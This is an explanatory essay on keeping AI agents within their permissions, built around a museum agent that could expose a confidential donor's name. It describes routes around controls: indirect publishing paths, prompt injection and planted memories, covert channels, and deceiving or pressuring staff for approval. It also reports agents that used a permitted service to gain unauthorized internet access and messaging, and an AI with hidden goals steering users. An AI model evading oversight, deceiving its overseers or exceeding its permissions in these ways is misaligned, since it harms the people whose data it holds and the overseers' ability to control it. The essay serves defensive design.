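Whether people can build only systems they can check depends partly on what they want those systems to do. Nobody can currently certify that a large language model will always follow a rule, and Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defenses that rely on such a model may be impossible. A guarantee can instead rely on the host. The checks on access matrices and take-grant graphs account for every permitted action a party might choose, so nobody has to understand the model. But the checks do need a complete enough description of what those actions can do, which is harder to get for an agent that sends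 emails than for one that plays chess.

### Shielding

A similar approach exists for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a program called a shield that can give an agent a list of safe actions at every step, based on where each action could lead. Another version lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices.

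To build a shield, the designer specifies the bad states and writes an abstraction, a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The calculation then works backward:

1. Mark every bad state as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if every action available there could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states are lost.
4. In each remaining state, offer only the actions that can't lead to a lost state.

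The check must look ahead because the last chance to prevent an accident may come well before it. A car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has room to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a water tank that holds 100 liters and must not overflow. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 liters per second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. If no water flows out, opening the valve could add 6 liters, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 liters.

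For the museum, take five possible states of a confidential donor's name:

- Stored: the name is only in the donor record.
- Draft: the name is also in an unfinished note.
- Ready: the name is in a note marked "ready".
- Clean: the agent has written a note that doesn't contain the name.
- Public: the name is on the website.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Publish the record | Public |
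| Stored | Copy the name into a note | Draft |
| Stored | Write a note without the name | Clean |
| Draft | Mark the note "ready" | Ready |
| Draft | Remove the name from the note | Clean |
| Ready | Remove the "ready" mark | Draft, or Public if the nightly program runs first |
| Clean | Mark the note "ready" | Clean |

Public is lost from the start. Ready is lost too, because the agent's only action there might come too late. Draft isn't lost, because the agent can still remove the name. Stored and Clean aren't lost either, because each has an action that leads to Clean. The calculation therefore stops with two lost states.

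If the museum hides only "publish the record", the agent can still go from Stored to Draft to Ready, and the nightly program will then complete the move to Public. The shield hides "publish the record" in Stored and "mark the note ready" in Draft, so the agent can never reach Public but can still mark clean notes as ready. Hiding "mark the note ready" everywhere would also protect the name, but then no notes would reach the website.

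Iyer and Suresh Babu's gating also changes which tools are available at each step, but someone must first label each tool's risk. The shield finds the danger in "mark the note ready" by following the action's consequences. It works whatever the agent's goals or training, but it hides an action only if the abstraction includes a way for that action to end badly.

The shield's protection depends on how accurate the abstraction is. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any behavior outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield doesn't guard against it. If someone at the museum connected the drafts folder to the website, the museum's shield would still treat Draft as safe. The host would also need a reliable way to distinguish Draft from Clean, and checking for a donor's name isn't enough, because a note can identify a donor without it.

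Shields that deal with chance usually require exact probabilities, which designers seldom know. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use samples of the environment's past behavior to estimate a range for each probability, then plan for the worst values in those ranges. The owner sets a maximum acceptable chance of breaking the rule, which the shield treats as a budget. It allows a choice only if the worst-case expected risk afterwards fits within what remains. The guarantee holds with high confidence, but not certainty. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield can allow more actions.

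In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates sometimes exceeded the limit. But even a good set of samples helps only while the environment keeps behaving as it did when someone collected them. Records of how the nightly program behaved would be of little use after someone rewrote the program.

Building a shield is easiest in a simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model from a simulated grid world, where an agent might have to cross slippery tiles beside lava. This works because the simulation's code includes everything that can happen there. The museum has no such code for its staff, visitors and software.

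### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

Even a perfect model doesn't protect anyone if the real software behaves differently. Bishop calls a model "safe" if nobody in it can gain an unwanted right or piece of information, and a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. People analyze safety far more often than security because safety is much easier to demonstrate.

seL4 is a rare case of a working system with proofs about its code. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* presents proofs of two properties. Authority confinement limits how a program's authority can change, and integrity limits what a program can modify. A computer checked the proofs, which apply to the kernel's C code. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* adds a proof that the kernel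 controls where information can go, provided that people configure it as the proof requires.

These guarantees are unusually strong, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several conditions. The hardware must work as expected and be free of tampering, and certain low-level code, including the code that starts the system, must be correct. According to seL4's documentation, some properties hold only on certain platforms or configurations. On seL4's website, its developers advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because they are "much more likely to cause problems".

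seL4's proof repository also contains a version of the take-grant model, but nobody has connected it to the kernel's code. In Bishop's terms, results from that version are about safety, while the integrity proofs come much closer to security.

The museum could configure seL4 to run the agent's tools without any authority over the website. Within the limits of the proofs, the agent couldn't gain that authority even by writing its own scripts. But the museum has deliberately given the nightly program permission to read notes and write to the website. The kernel can enforce those permissions, though it can't determine whether a particular note should go online. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

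### When each action is allowed but the result isn't

Some policies are difficult to enforce even with a complete record of what an agent did. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free, and the assistant offers slot 10 if a particular busy slot is an ordinary meeting but slot 11 if it is a confidential job interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but a colleague who knew the pattern could learn about the interview.

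To rule this out, the policy has to compare two possible runs, t and t′:

if request(t) = request(t′) and permitted(t) = permitted(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

Here, "permitted" is the information the assistant may use in its answer, and "disclosed" is what it tells people. If two cases differ only in the forbidden information, the assistant must give the same answer in both.

A single run can't violate this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore allow every run and miss every violation, however intelligent it is. A stricter guard could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons, much as ChainCaps narrows the permissions on everything an agent writes, but it would block innocent messages too.

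Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as guards, with 30 trials each. When shown one action at a time, eight models never blocked the leaking assistant, and the ninth blocked it in three trials. When shown both runs together, eight models caught the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17. All nine always blocked an openly forbidden action, so they weren't approving everything.

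This doesn't mean that agents often leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 scheduling trials. An early analysis seemed to find one, but the software was counting a difference in wording between the two conditions. The assistant had offered the same slots in both.

Another failure can be caught within a single run. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, a calendar task in which several individually permitted disclosures could add up to more than the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked whether each action fit the task only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total disclosure prevented every failure without blocking any legitimate runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

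Giving the assistant only a list of free and busy times is a simpler way to prevent the scheduling leak than comparing runs, because its offers then can't depend on why a time is busy. The assistant may be less useful, since it can't move a minor meeting to make room for an important one. Blanking out confidential donors' names would protect the museum in the same way.

### Where a guarantee is possible

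Someone can guarantee in advance that the remaining actions won't produce the forbidden result if they can describe everything that affects it, including the rules for how new objects and permissions appear. A water tank and many permission systems are simple enough to describe this way. The guarantee covers every action the agent could choose, so it doesn't weaken if the agent gets better at choosing.

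Pandey and colleagues also built a tool, AL-SYNTH, that checks such descriptions for permitted sequences that break a policy. In tests of up to twelve steps on a small model with 11 actions, it found the shortest such sequence in less than a tenth of a second. If it finds none, a sequence longer than those it searched could still break the policy. Its creators tested it on small, tidy models, and a real office would be much harder to describe.

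General-purpose agents are hard to check because their actions and permissions don't stay fixed. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast them with phone apps. A developer can list an app's permissions before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can examine the code to see why it needs them. An agent puts together a new sequence of actions for each request and may need different permissions each time. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend writing policies in languages that software can analyze, so that the software can work out how each change affects what the agent may do.

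The museum could probably get a useful guarantee about its files, accounts and programs if it repeated the check whenever they changed. It could establish that the agent will never hold the website's password, and it could find the path through the nightly program. Describing everything that a person or program might do after reading one of the agent's notes would be much harder.

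## Can permitted writing supply the missing action?

A note does nothing until someone or something reads it. The museum knows what its "mail newsletter" tool does each time it runs, but the effect of "write note" depends on who reads the note and how they respond.

An agent's text can have four kinds of reader:

| Reader | What the text can become | Example at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Published content, a setting or an instruction | The nightly program copies a note to the website |
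| Another agent | A request, or a fact it relies on | A website agent acts on a note asking it to update a page |
| The same agent in a later session | A memory or a standing instruction | The agent finds its old note saying that donors no longer mind publicity |
| A person | Advice, or a reason to approve something | A curator publishes a record because the agent recommended it |

### Permission and authority

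In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) distinguishes a party's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is what it can cause directly or through others. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to change the file without having permission. If Alice began checking his requests, his authority would shrink, even though nobody's permissions had changed.

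An agent's permissions are the actions it is allowed to take directly, while its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including indirect ones. The museum's agent has no permission to change the website, but it has the authority to put text on it. Miller finds it unclear whether the principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous.

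Miller also compares ways to check whether one party could affect something. Looking up the party's current permissions is easy but unsafe, because it misses indirect access. Working out exactly what the party could cause is intractable, because it depends on how every program will behave. An owner can instead assume that every program might do anything its permissions allow, or use what is known about how some programs behave.

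Suppose the museum rewrote the nightly program to reject any note the agent had written or edited. The three practical checks would give these answers about the path through that program:

| What the museum checks | Original program | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current permissions | No path | No path |
| All connections, assuming that programs might do anything they are permitted to | Possible path | Possible path |
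| All connections, plus the nightly program's known behavior | Possible path | No path |

The first check misses the danger, and the second can't detect the repair. The third gets both right, but only because the museum can read the program's code and know what it will do, which nobody can do with a language model. If a second agent reads the notes, the museum therefore has to assume that the agent might use any of its permissions in response.

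### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known case of this kind of authority. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing information.

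None of the obvious patches worked well. The compiler could have refused to write users' output to its own directory, but some users might have had a legitimate reason to want it there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare then let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities.

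Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler, which had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate. Hardy preferred to solve this with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Someone with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The compiler's code was correct until the company gave the compiler a new permission. The museum could make a similar mistake. Suppose it set up the nightly program when only staff wrote notes, so "ready" always meant that a staff member had approved the text. The program would become unsafe when the museum gave its agent the "write note" tool, even though nobody had changed the program.

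### Three places to repair the website path

The museum could close this path at the agent's menu, at the "ready" mark or at the nightly program.

| Repair | What it achieves | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Take "write note" off the agent's menu | This agent can't put text in the folder | The museum loses useful notes, and the path reopens if any agent gets another tool that writes there |
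| Let only staff set the mark | The agent can draft notes, but can't release them | Staff have to read every note before it goes online |
| Limit what the nightly program publishes | The limit covers every writer, including agents added later | Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and the website becomes less flexible |

To reserve the "ready" mark for staff, the museum has to store it somewhere the agent can't write. If the mark is just a word at the top of the note, the agent can type it. The mark should also apply to one exact version of the note. Otherwise a staff member could approve a harmless draft and the agent could add a donor's name before the program runs. A mark that meets both conditions works much like Hardy's capability, because it identifies a text and authorizes its publication.

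The nightly program could also accept only certain kinds of content, such as opening hours and object titles from the public catalog. This would suit a simple website, but not one that publishes essays.

The museum's best option is probably to have the nightly program check for a staff mark on the exact version it is about to publish. Every note on this path goes through that program, so the check doesn't depend on anyone remembering which agents can write to the folder. Removing "write note" is the quickest repair, but also the easiest to undo by accident. With the check in place, the remaining risk is that a person approves something they shouldn't.

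### Writing for a language model

Developers can stop ordinary programs from treating data as instructions. In SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. The standard defense sends the command and the text separately, so the database can never run the text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models. A model receives instructions and data as one stream and predicts what comes next. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model could use every tool the model has.

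In a smart-home example from Ji and colleagues, a guest may leave messages but may not open the front door. The agent serves both the guest and the owner, and it can read messages and open the door. When the owner asks to hear the guest's messages, one of them could contain an instruction to let the guest in. The researchers tried this against SecAlign, a training method meant to make models resist planted instructions, and found that the attack was still practical.

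When a request passes between agents, the limits on it can get lost. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who lets one agent read an inbox and summarize the invoices. One message in the inbox contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent, but leaves out the rule that the task is read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service, which can't trace the request back to the email, accepts it.

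Surapani and colleagues note that this differs from a confused deputy in an operating system. The model's decision depends on wording and partly on chance, and the harmful request arrives inside ordinary content, whereas Hardy's compiler received it as an explicit file name. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) examines a similar chain, in which a research agent's findings can reach an agent that carries out actions. Its design uses signed tokens tied to the current task, so a persuasive summary doesn't grant any permission.

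An agent can also leave text for itself. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four ways in which content gets into an agent's long-term memory:

1. Something the agent reads tells it to save the content.
2. The agent judges that the content meets its rules for what to remember.
3. The agent condenses its history because the session is ending or has grown too long.
4. The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

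Blocking explicit requests to "remember this" deals only with the first of these. The others are routine housekeeping and can preserve a false or planted statement without anyone asking. Some hosts also load certain files automatically at the start of each session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that writing to such a file effectively schedules a future read.

The delay between saving a note and acting on it makes a menu harder to check. In March, the museum's agent might save a note saying that donors no longer mind publicity. The note does no harm while the agent can't publish. If the museum adds a publishing tool in June for a batch of public records, the agent may act on the old note. Reviewing the June menu wouldn't reveal the problem.

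### The confinement problem

In these examples, the text is at least visible. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program couldn't pass the data to its owner. Keeping it away from the customer's other files isn't enough, because it could still leak the data it was given. Lampson described three kinds of channel:

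- Storage channels, such as a file that the program can write and its owner can read.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program. Its owner needs a copy, and the amounts on it could encode data.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

The museum's notes folder is a storage channel, and its newsletter is a legitimate channel. The exact minute when the agent sends the newsletter could be a covert channel.

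According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Covert Channels III*, a covert channel that uses storage requires a shared object with an attribute that the sender can change and the receiver can observe. The sender and receiver also need a way to start and take turns. Almost all shared equipment meets these conditions. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

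Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even reading a file or waiting for the processor can affect something that others can observe. An owner who allows some sharing has to find every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this in a system of even moderate complexity. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, by Kemmerer, later gave developers a systematic way to search for channels throughout a program's life and increase their confidence that they have found them all.

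Random interference doesn't close a channel either. Lampson noted that if a program affects a computer's performance at all, a suitable code can get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. The Multicians recollection describes a test on a busy computer at MIT in which one process passed typed words to another through such a channel, with an occasional X arriving in place of a letter.

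Owners can narrow these channels by making a program's visible behavior follow a fixed pattern. This may mean slowing the program down or having it do pointless work, which wastes computing resources. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson concluded that owners can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones reduces performance unreasonably. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) recommends eliminating a channel if possible and otherwise reducing its bandwidth, the rate at which it carries information. The US government's catalog of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, includes a control that calls for organizations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, but the catalog's standard set omits this control even for high-risk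 systems.

Whether a narrow channel is acceptable depends on how much information the secret contains. At one bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters of plain text. Cutting the rate to one bit per hour leaves 24 bits a day, which would make copying the museum's archive too slow to be practical. But 12 bits are enough to identify one donor among 4,096, so in half a day the agent could still reveal who gave a particular painting.

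Covert channels are a minor worry for the museum. They work only if someone outside is watching for the signal and knows the code, while anyone can read a name in the newsletter.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used a shared service they were permitted to use to gain internet access and a way to message one another. OpenAI hadn't enabled either for them.

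### Defenses and what they cost

Separating data from instructions works well when the reader is an ordinary program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that if an agent can write to folders containing programs or startup settings, its text may later run as code with someone else's permissions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, guards against a similar danger by keeping some settings folders read-only even when they are inside a folder the agent may write to, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This rarely gets in the agent's way, because its work seldom requires changing those folders. The same protection wouldn't help with the museum's website, because the nightly program already treats every note as plain data, and a donor's name does harm even as data.

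With language models, the separation is only partial. Developers can label outside text or train models to give it less weight, but David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, not stop them. The post favors a rule that lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the museum's agent could do only what a visitor could do while it was reading that visitor's email. That would protect the donor records well, but the agent couldn't look up a donor's gift while answering that donor's email.

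The rules also have to be stored where the agent can't write to them. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate checks tool calls against limits and approved lists that may not come from a model's output, even indirectly. If a payment must go to an account on the list, planted text can change which account the agent proposes but can't change the list. In one test, an attacking model saw the reason for each denial and kept trying over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized calls. This works because a host can compare an account number with a list, but it couldn't check a note the same way because no list could contain every acceptable note.

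Another defense is to track where content came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes recording for each stored item:

- what allows it to influence an action
- who may use it, and for what
- whether it can change
- where it came from and how it was made
- whether anyone can undo its effects
- whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act

It is easy to lose track of where a text came from. If the museum's agent summarizes a stranger's email in a note, the folder will show the agent as the author, so the record has to include what the agent had read. Data-flow budgets like those in ChainCaps track this, but they also restrict a lot of harmless writing.

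*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* applies the idea to memory. In its design, only an administrator can change the files that define an agent's identity and rules, and only outside the agent's normal operation. The agent can propose new memories but can't approve them, and the approval step rejects commands, tool permissions and free-form instructions for the future. These rules would prevent an agent from saving the museum's "donors no longer mind publicity" note as a new policy, but they would also prevent it from recording a useful new working habit as an instruction.

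An owner can also limit who reads what agents write. Under Lampson's version of this rule, a confined program may call an untrusted one only if the untrusted program is also confined. The museum would have to remove the nightly program's access to the website unless staff trust it not to release confidential text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing up agents' memory and privileges may be more durable than filtering their prompts.

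Isolation can interfere with ordinary work. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, which puts each tool behind a separate model, reduced task success by up to 34%. On tasks that needed several tools, it also raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases. They had some interest in the result because they were comparing IsolateGPT with their own system, SEAgent. Still, agents that can't read each other's work will probably have to repeat some of it.

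Clearing shared storage can stop a later session or another agent from reading what the agent wrote, but only if the owner clears every place the agent can write and does so before anything reads the text. If the museum emptied its notes folder each morning, the nightly program would already have published whatever was marked "ready". Clearing also deletes notes the agent needs for long tasks.

Clearing stored messages also does not stop an agent from writing new ones. OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July 2026, which wiped the messages stored there, but agents were using it to communicate again within days. The company has since been building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls meant to keep one compromised service from opening a route to the internet.

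## Can people be brought to supply the missing action?

The museum's staff can do what its agent can't. They can publish records, and messaging them is part of the agent's job, so a donor's name could reach the website like this:

1. A curator asks the agent to get record 212 onto the website before an exhibition opens.
2. The agent tidies up the record and messages another member of staff, asking them to publish it.
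3. The staff member sees that the record looks complete and publishes it.
4. Anyone who visits the website can read the name of a donor who asked for confidentiality.

The agent only sent a message, and the staff member had permission to publish. Neither needs to have meant harm. The agent may not have known the donor's terms, and the staff member may have assumed the agent had checked them.

Staff can also add "publish record" to the agent's menu. Publishing one record by mistake exposes one donor, but adding the tool lets the agent publish any record from then on.

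In some ways a person is a better safeguard than a program, because a staff member can look up the donor's agreement, notice that a request is odd and refuse it. But an agent that is refused can ask someone else. Suppose eight people can publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so without checking. If the agent asks all eight, the chance that at least one publishes without checking is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The museum can prevent this by attaching each refusal to the record and blocking publication until someone resolves the refusal.

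### Requests, persuasion, deception and pressure

The agent could approach the staff member in four ways:

| Approach | What the agent writes | What the decision then rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | It needs record 212 published, can't do this itself and hasn't checked the donor's terms | The facts and the staff member's judgment |
| Honest persuasion | The exhibition opens on Saturday and visitors keep asking about the painting | True reasons, chosen by the agent |
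| Deception | The donor has agreed to publicity, although the agent has no evidence of this | A false belief |
| Pressure | The staff member will be to blame if the exhibition fails, repeated every hour | A wish to make the messages stop |

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons and sound arguments, while manipulation misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases. Deception is manipulation intended to give someone a false belief.

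A safe design must let the agent openly ask people to act, because an agent that can't hand a task to a person has more reason to look for another way to do it. A request also brings the decision to someone who may know about the donor. If the museum banned all messages about publishing, the agent could no longer ask staff to publish, but it would have more reason to use the notes folder.

The museum wants a person's approval because the person can contribute knowledge or judgment that the agent lacks. If the agent gets that approval by giving the person false information or by making refusal unpleasant enough, it defeats the purpose of asking.

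Honest persuasion is harder to classify. The curator may want to hear why a record matters, but a selection of true reasons can still mislead, and an agent can be sincerely wrong. The museum therefore shouldn't rely on staff recognizing misleading messages. If staff always look up the donor's terms in the museum's own files, a false claim about those terms does little damage.

### The AI-box games

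Long before language models existed, people worried that a confined AI would talk its way out. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought a very intelligent AI would be safe in sealed hardware with a single text channel, because they could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat while one of them played the gatekeeper. He would pay the gatekeeper $10 if they hadn't agreed to release the AI after at least two hours.

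Yudkowsky won that game, and a second one with $20 at stake, and then wrote down rules for future games:

- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats.
- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none.
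- The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult anyone.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

*Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his total to three wins in five games.

Other players had mixed results. Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit and won many, but not all, of them. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after an earlier loss. Tuxedage still thought the gatekeeper should win by default, and called an AI victory "the exception rather than the norm". The AI also won the game described in *I played the AI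 box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

These results can't provide a success rate. The players weren't a random sample, because Yudkowsky chose whom to play and the later players sought out the game. Even with a random sample, Yudkowsky's three wins in five games would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

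Secrecy makes the AI-box experiments even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private so that onlookers couldn't read the winning argument, decide that it wouldn't have worked on them and dismiss the result. His worry is reasonable because a good persuader would use different arguments on different people. But without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a role-play. One person who read the log of Tuxedage's win as the AI confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but this is little evidence of how well the argument would work on a real gatekeeper.

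The rules made a release less likely in some ways and more likely in others. A human played the AI, had only a few hours, and couldn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into releasing it unknowingly. But a release did no real damage, and the gatekeeper had to decide alone. A commenter on the frustrated AI player's account points out that a real gatekeeper could think about a plausible argument overnight and ask other people about it.

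The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage no longer agreed with the decision after thinking it over. With a real AI, that change of mind would have come too late. Similarly, if the museum publishes a donor's name, other people may copy it before the museum takes it down.

### An AI that only answers questions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg studied a more restricted design in *Thinking Inside the Box*, an Oracle AI that cannot act physically and can only answer questions in text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, argues that confining a superintelligent Oracle wouldn't make it safe, because it could offer each person whatever they wanted most, exploit rivalries within the organization running it, or make itself so useful that nobody dared to turn it off.

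The paper still recommends confinement, because it removes every escape that doesn't go through a person and because owners can add other precautions. Several of these limit what a persuasive system can do:

- Allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". This slows down any attempt at manipulation, although the system could still steer people through its choice of answers.
- Reset the system after each run, so that it can't carry out a long plan.
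- Put the same question to several different Oracles that can't communicate. A lie is likely to succeed only if they all happen to tell the same one.
- Check a random sample of answers, choosing which ones only after the Oracle has given them, so that it can't behave well just for the test.

Random checks work better against frequent lies than rare ones. If 1% of an Oracle's answers were false, a check of 1,000 random answers would almost certainly find at least one. If only one in 10,000 were false, the same check would miss them all about 90% of the time. An agent that lied only in its message about a particular donor would probably pass.

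To adapt the idea of restricting answers, the museum could replace the agent's free-text messages about publishing with a form. The agent would enter the record number and the deadline, and the museum's database would fill in the donor's terms. The agent could still make an open request, but would have very little room to argue.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

Controlled experiments provide better evidence than role-plays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

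| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. Even after this coaching, the AI did better. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

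Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Such a limit therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

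The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The museum cares more about what people do than what they think. In the fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. In a separate project with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI increased petition signing by 19.7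 percentage points. But they found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behavior, so a 13-point shift in someone's opinion is a poor guide to whether they would press a button.

Wachowiak and colleagues came closer to the museum's situation. They had 120 people make decisions with help from an AI that, in half of the scenarios, had a hidden goal, such as promoting the weaker of two job candidates or an investment with a high fee for the broker. In one scenario, a coding agent tried to persuade the user to widen its access by letting it read and change everything in their home folder. Across the four scenarios, people made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some would presumably have made the same choice anyway, so this figure overstates the AI's influence. Giving the AI the participant's personality scores and answers about their relevant experience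 made no significant difference.

### From survey participants to gatekeepers

A trained gatekeeper should be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who were paid volunteers, had agreed to a conversation and had no duty to keep their opinions. Most policy questions can't be settled by checking a file, but a gatekeeper has a rule to follow and a donor's agreement to consult. A gatekeeper can also end the conversation, wait a day or ask a colleague.

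People may also learn to resist. In an experiment described in the newsletter Import AI (2025), participants paired with an AI persuader were persuaded less as the sessions went on, perhaps because they grew used to its style. Knowing the topic may help a little too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was more persuasive than humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less.

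Other differences favor the agent. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants, whereas the museum's agent may have given its colleagues months of reliable help. The agent can also choose whom to ask and when, and it only has to succeed once. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters less here than it would for an election months away, because a staff member can publish a record in seconds.

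These experiments are therefore strong evidence that an AI can change what ordinary people think and do in a single conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can sway a gatekeeper who checks one specific fact before acting. I would be surprised if 65% of trained staff released a record that their own files marked as confidential, but none of these studies tested that.

### Approval prompts and habituation

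Many agents constantly ask for approval. A coding agent, for example, may wait for its user to click "allow" before running a command. Adam and colleagues note that these prompts cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because they see too many. They add that the prompts rely on users understanding what an action will do from seeing, for example, a shell command.

Fatigue is partly habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.8% of the time and finish sooner than a careful colleague. Nearly every working day feels the same, so they see no sign that they have stopped checking. If their chance of catching a dangerous request falls from 95% to 50%, ten times as many get through.

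In these conditions, an agent could get a dangerous action approved without persuading anyone, because the request arrived among hundreds of harmless ones. An owner can't tell from a high approval rate whether this is happening, because careful users would also approve most requests if most were safe. The owner could find out by adding a few test requests that users ought to refuse and setting the host never to carry them out.

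Asking staff for approval less often helps more than asking more forcefully. The museum could let its agent write ordinary notes without approval and prompt staff only before publishing. Each prompt should describe the effect, such as "this will show the donor's name to the public", so that staff don't have to work it out from a tool name and a record number.

### When a model gives the approval

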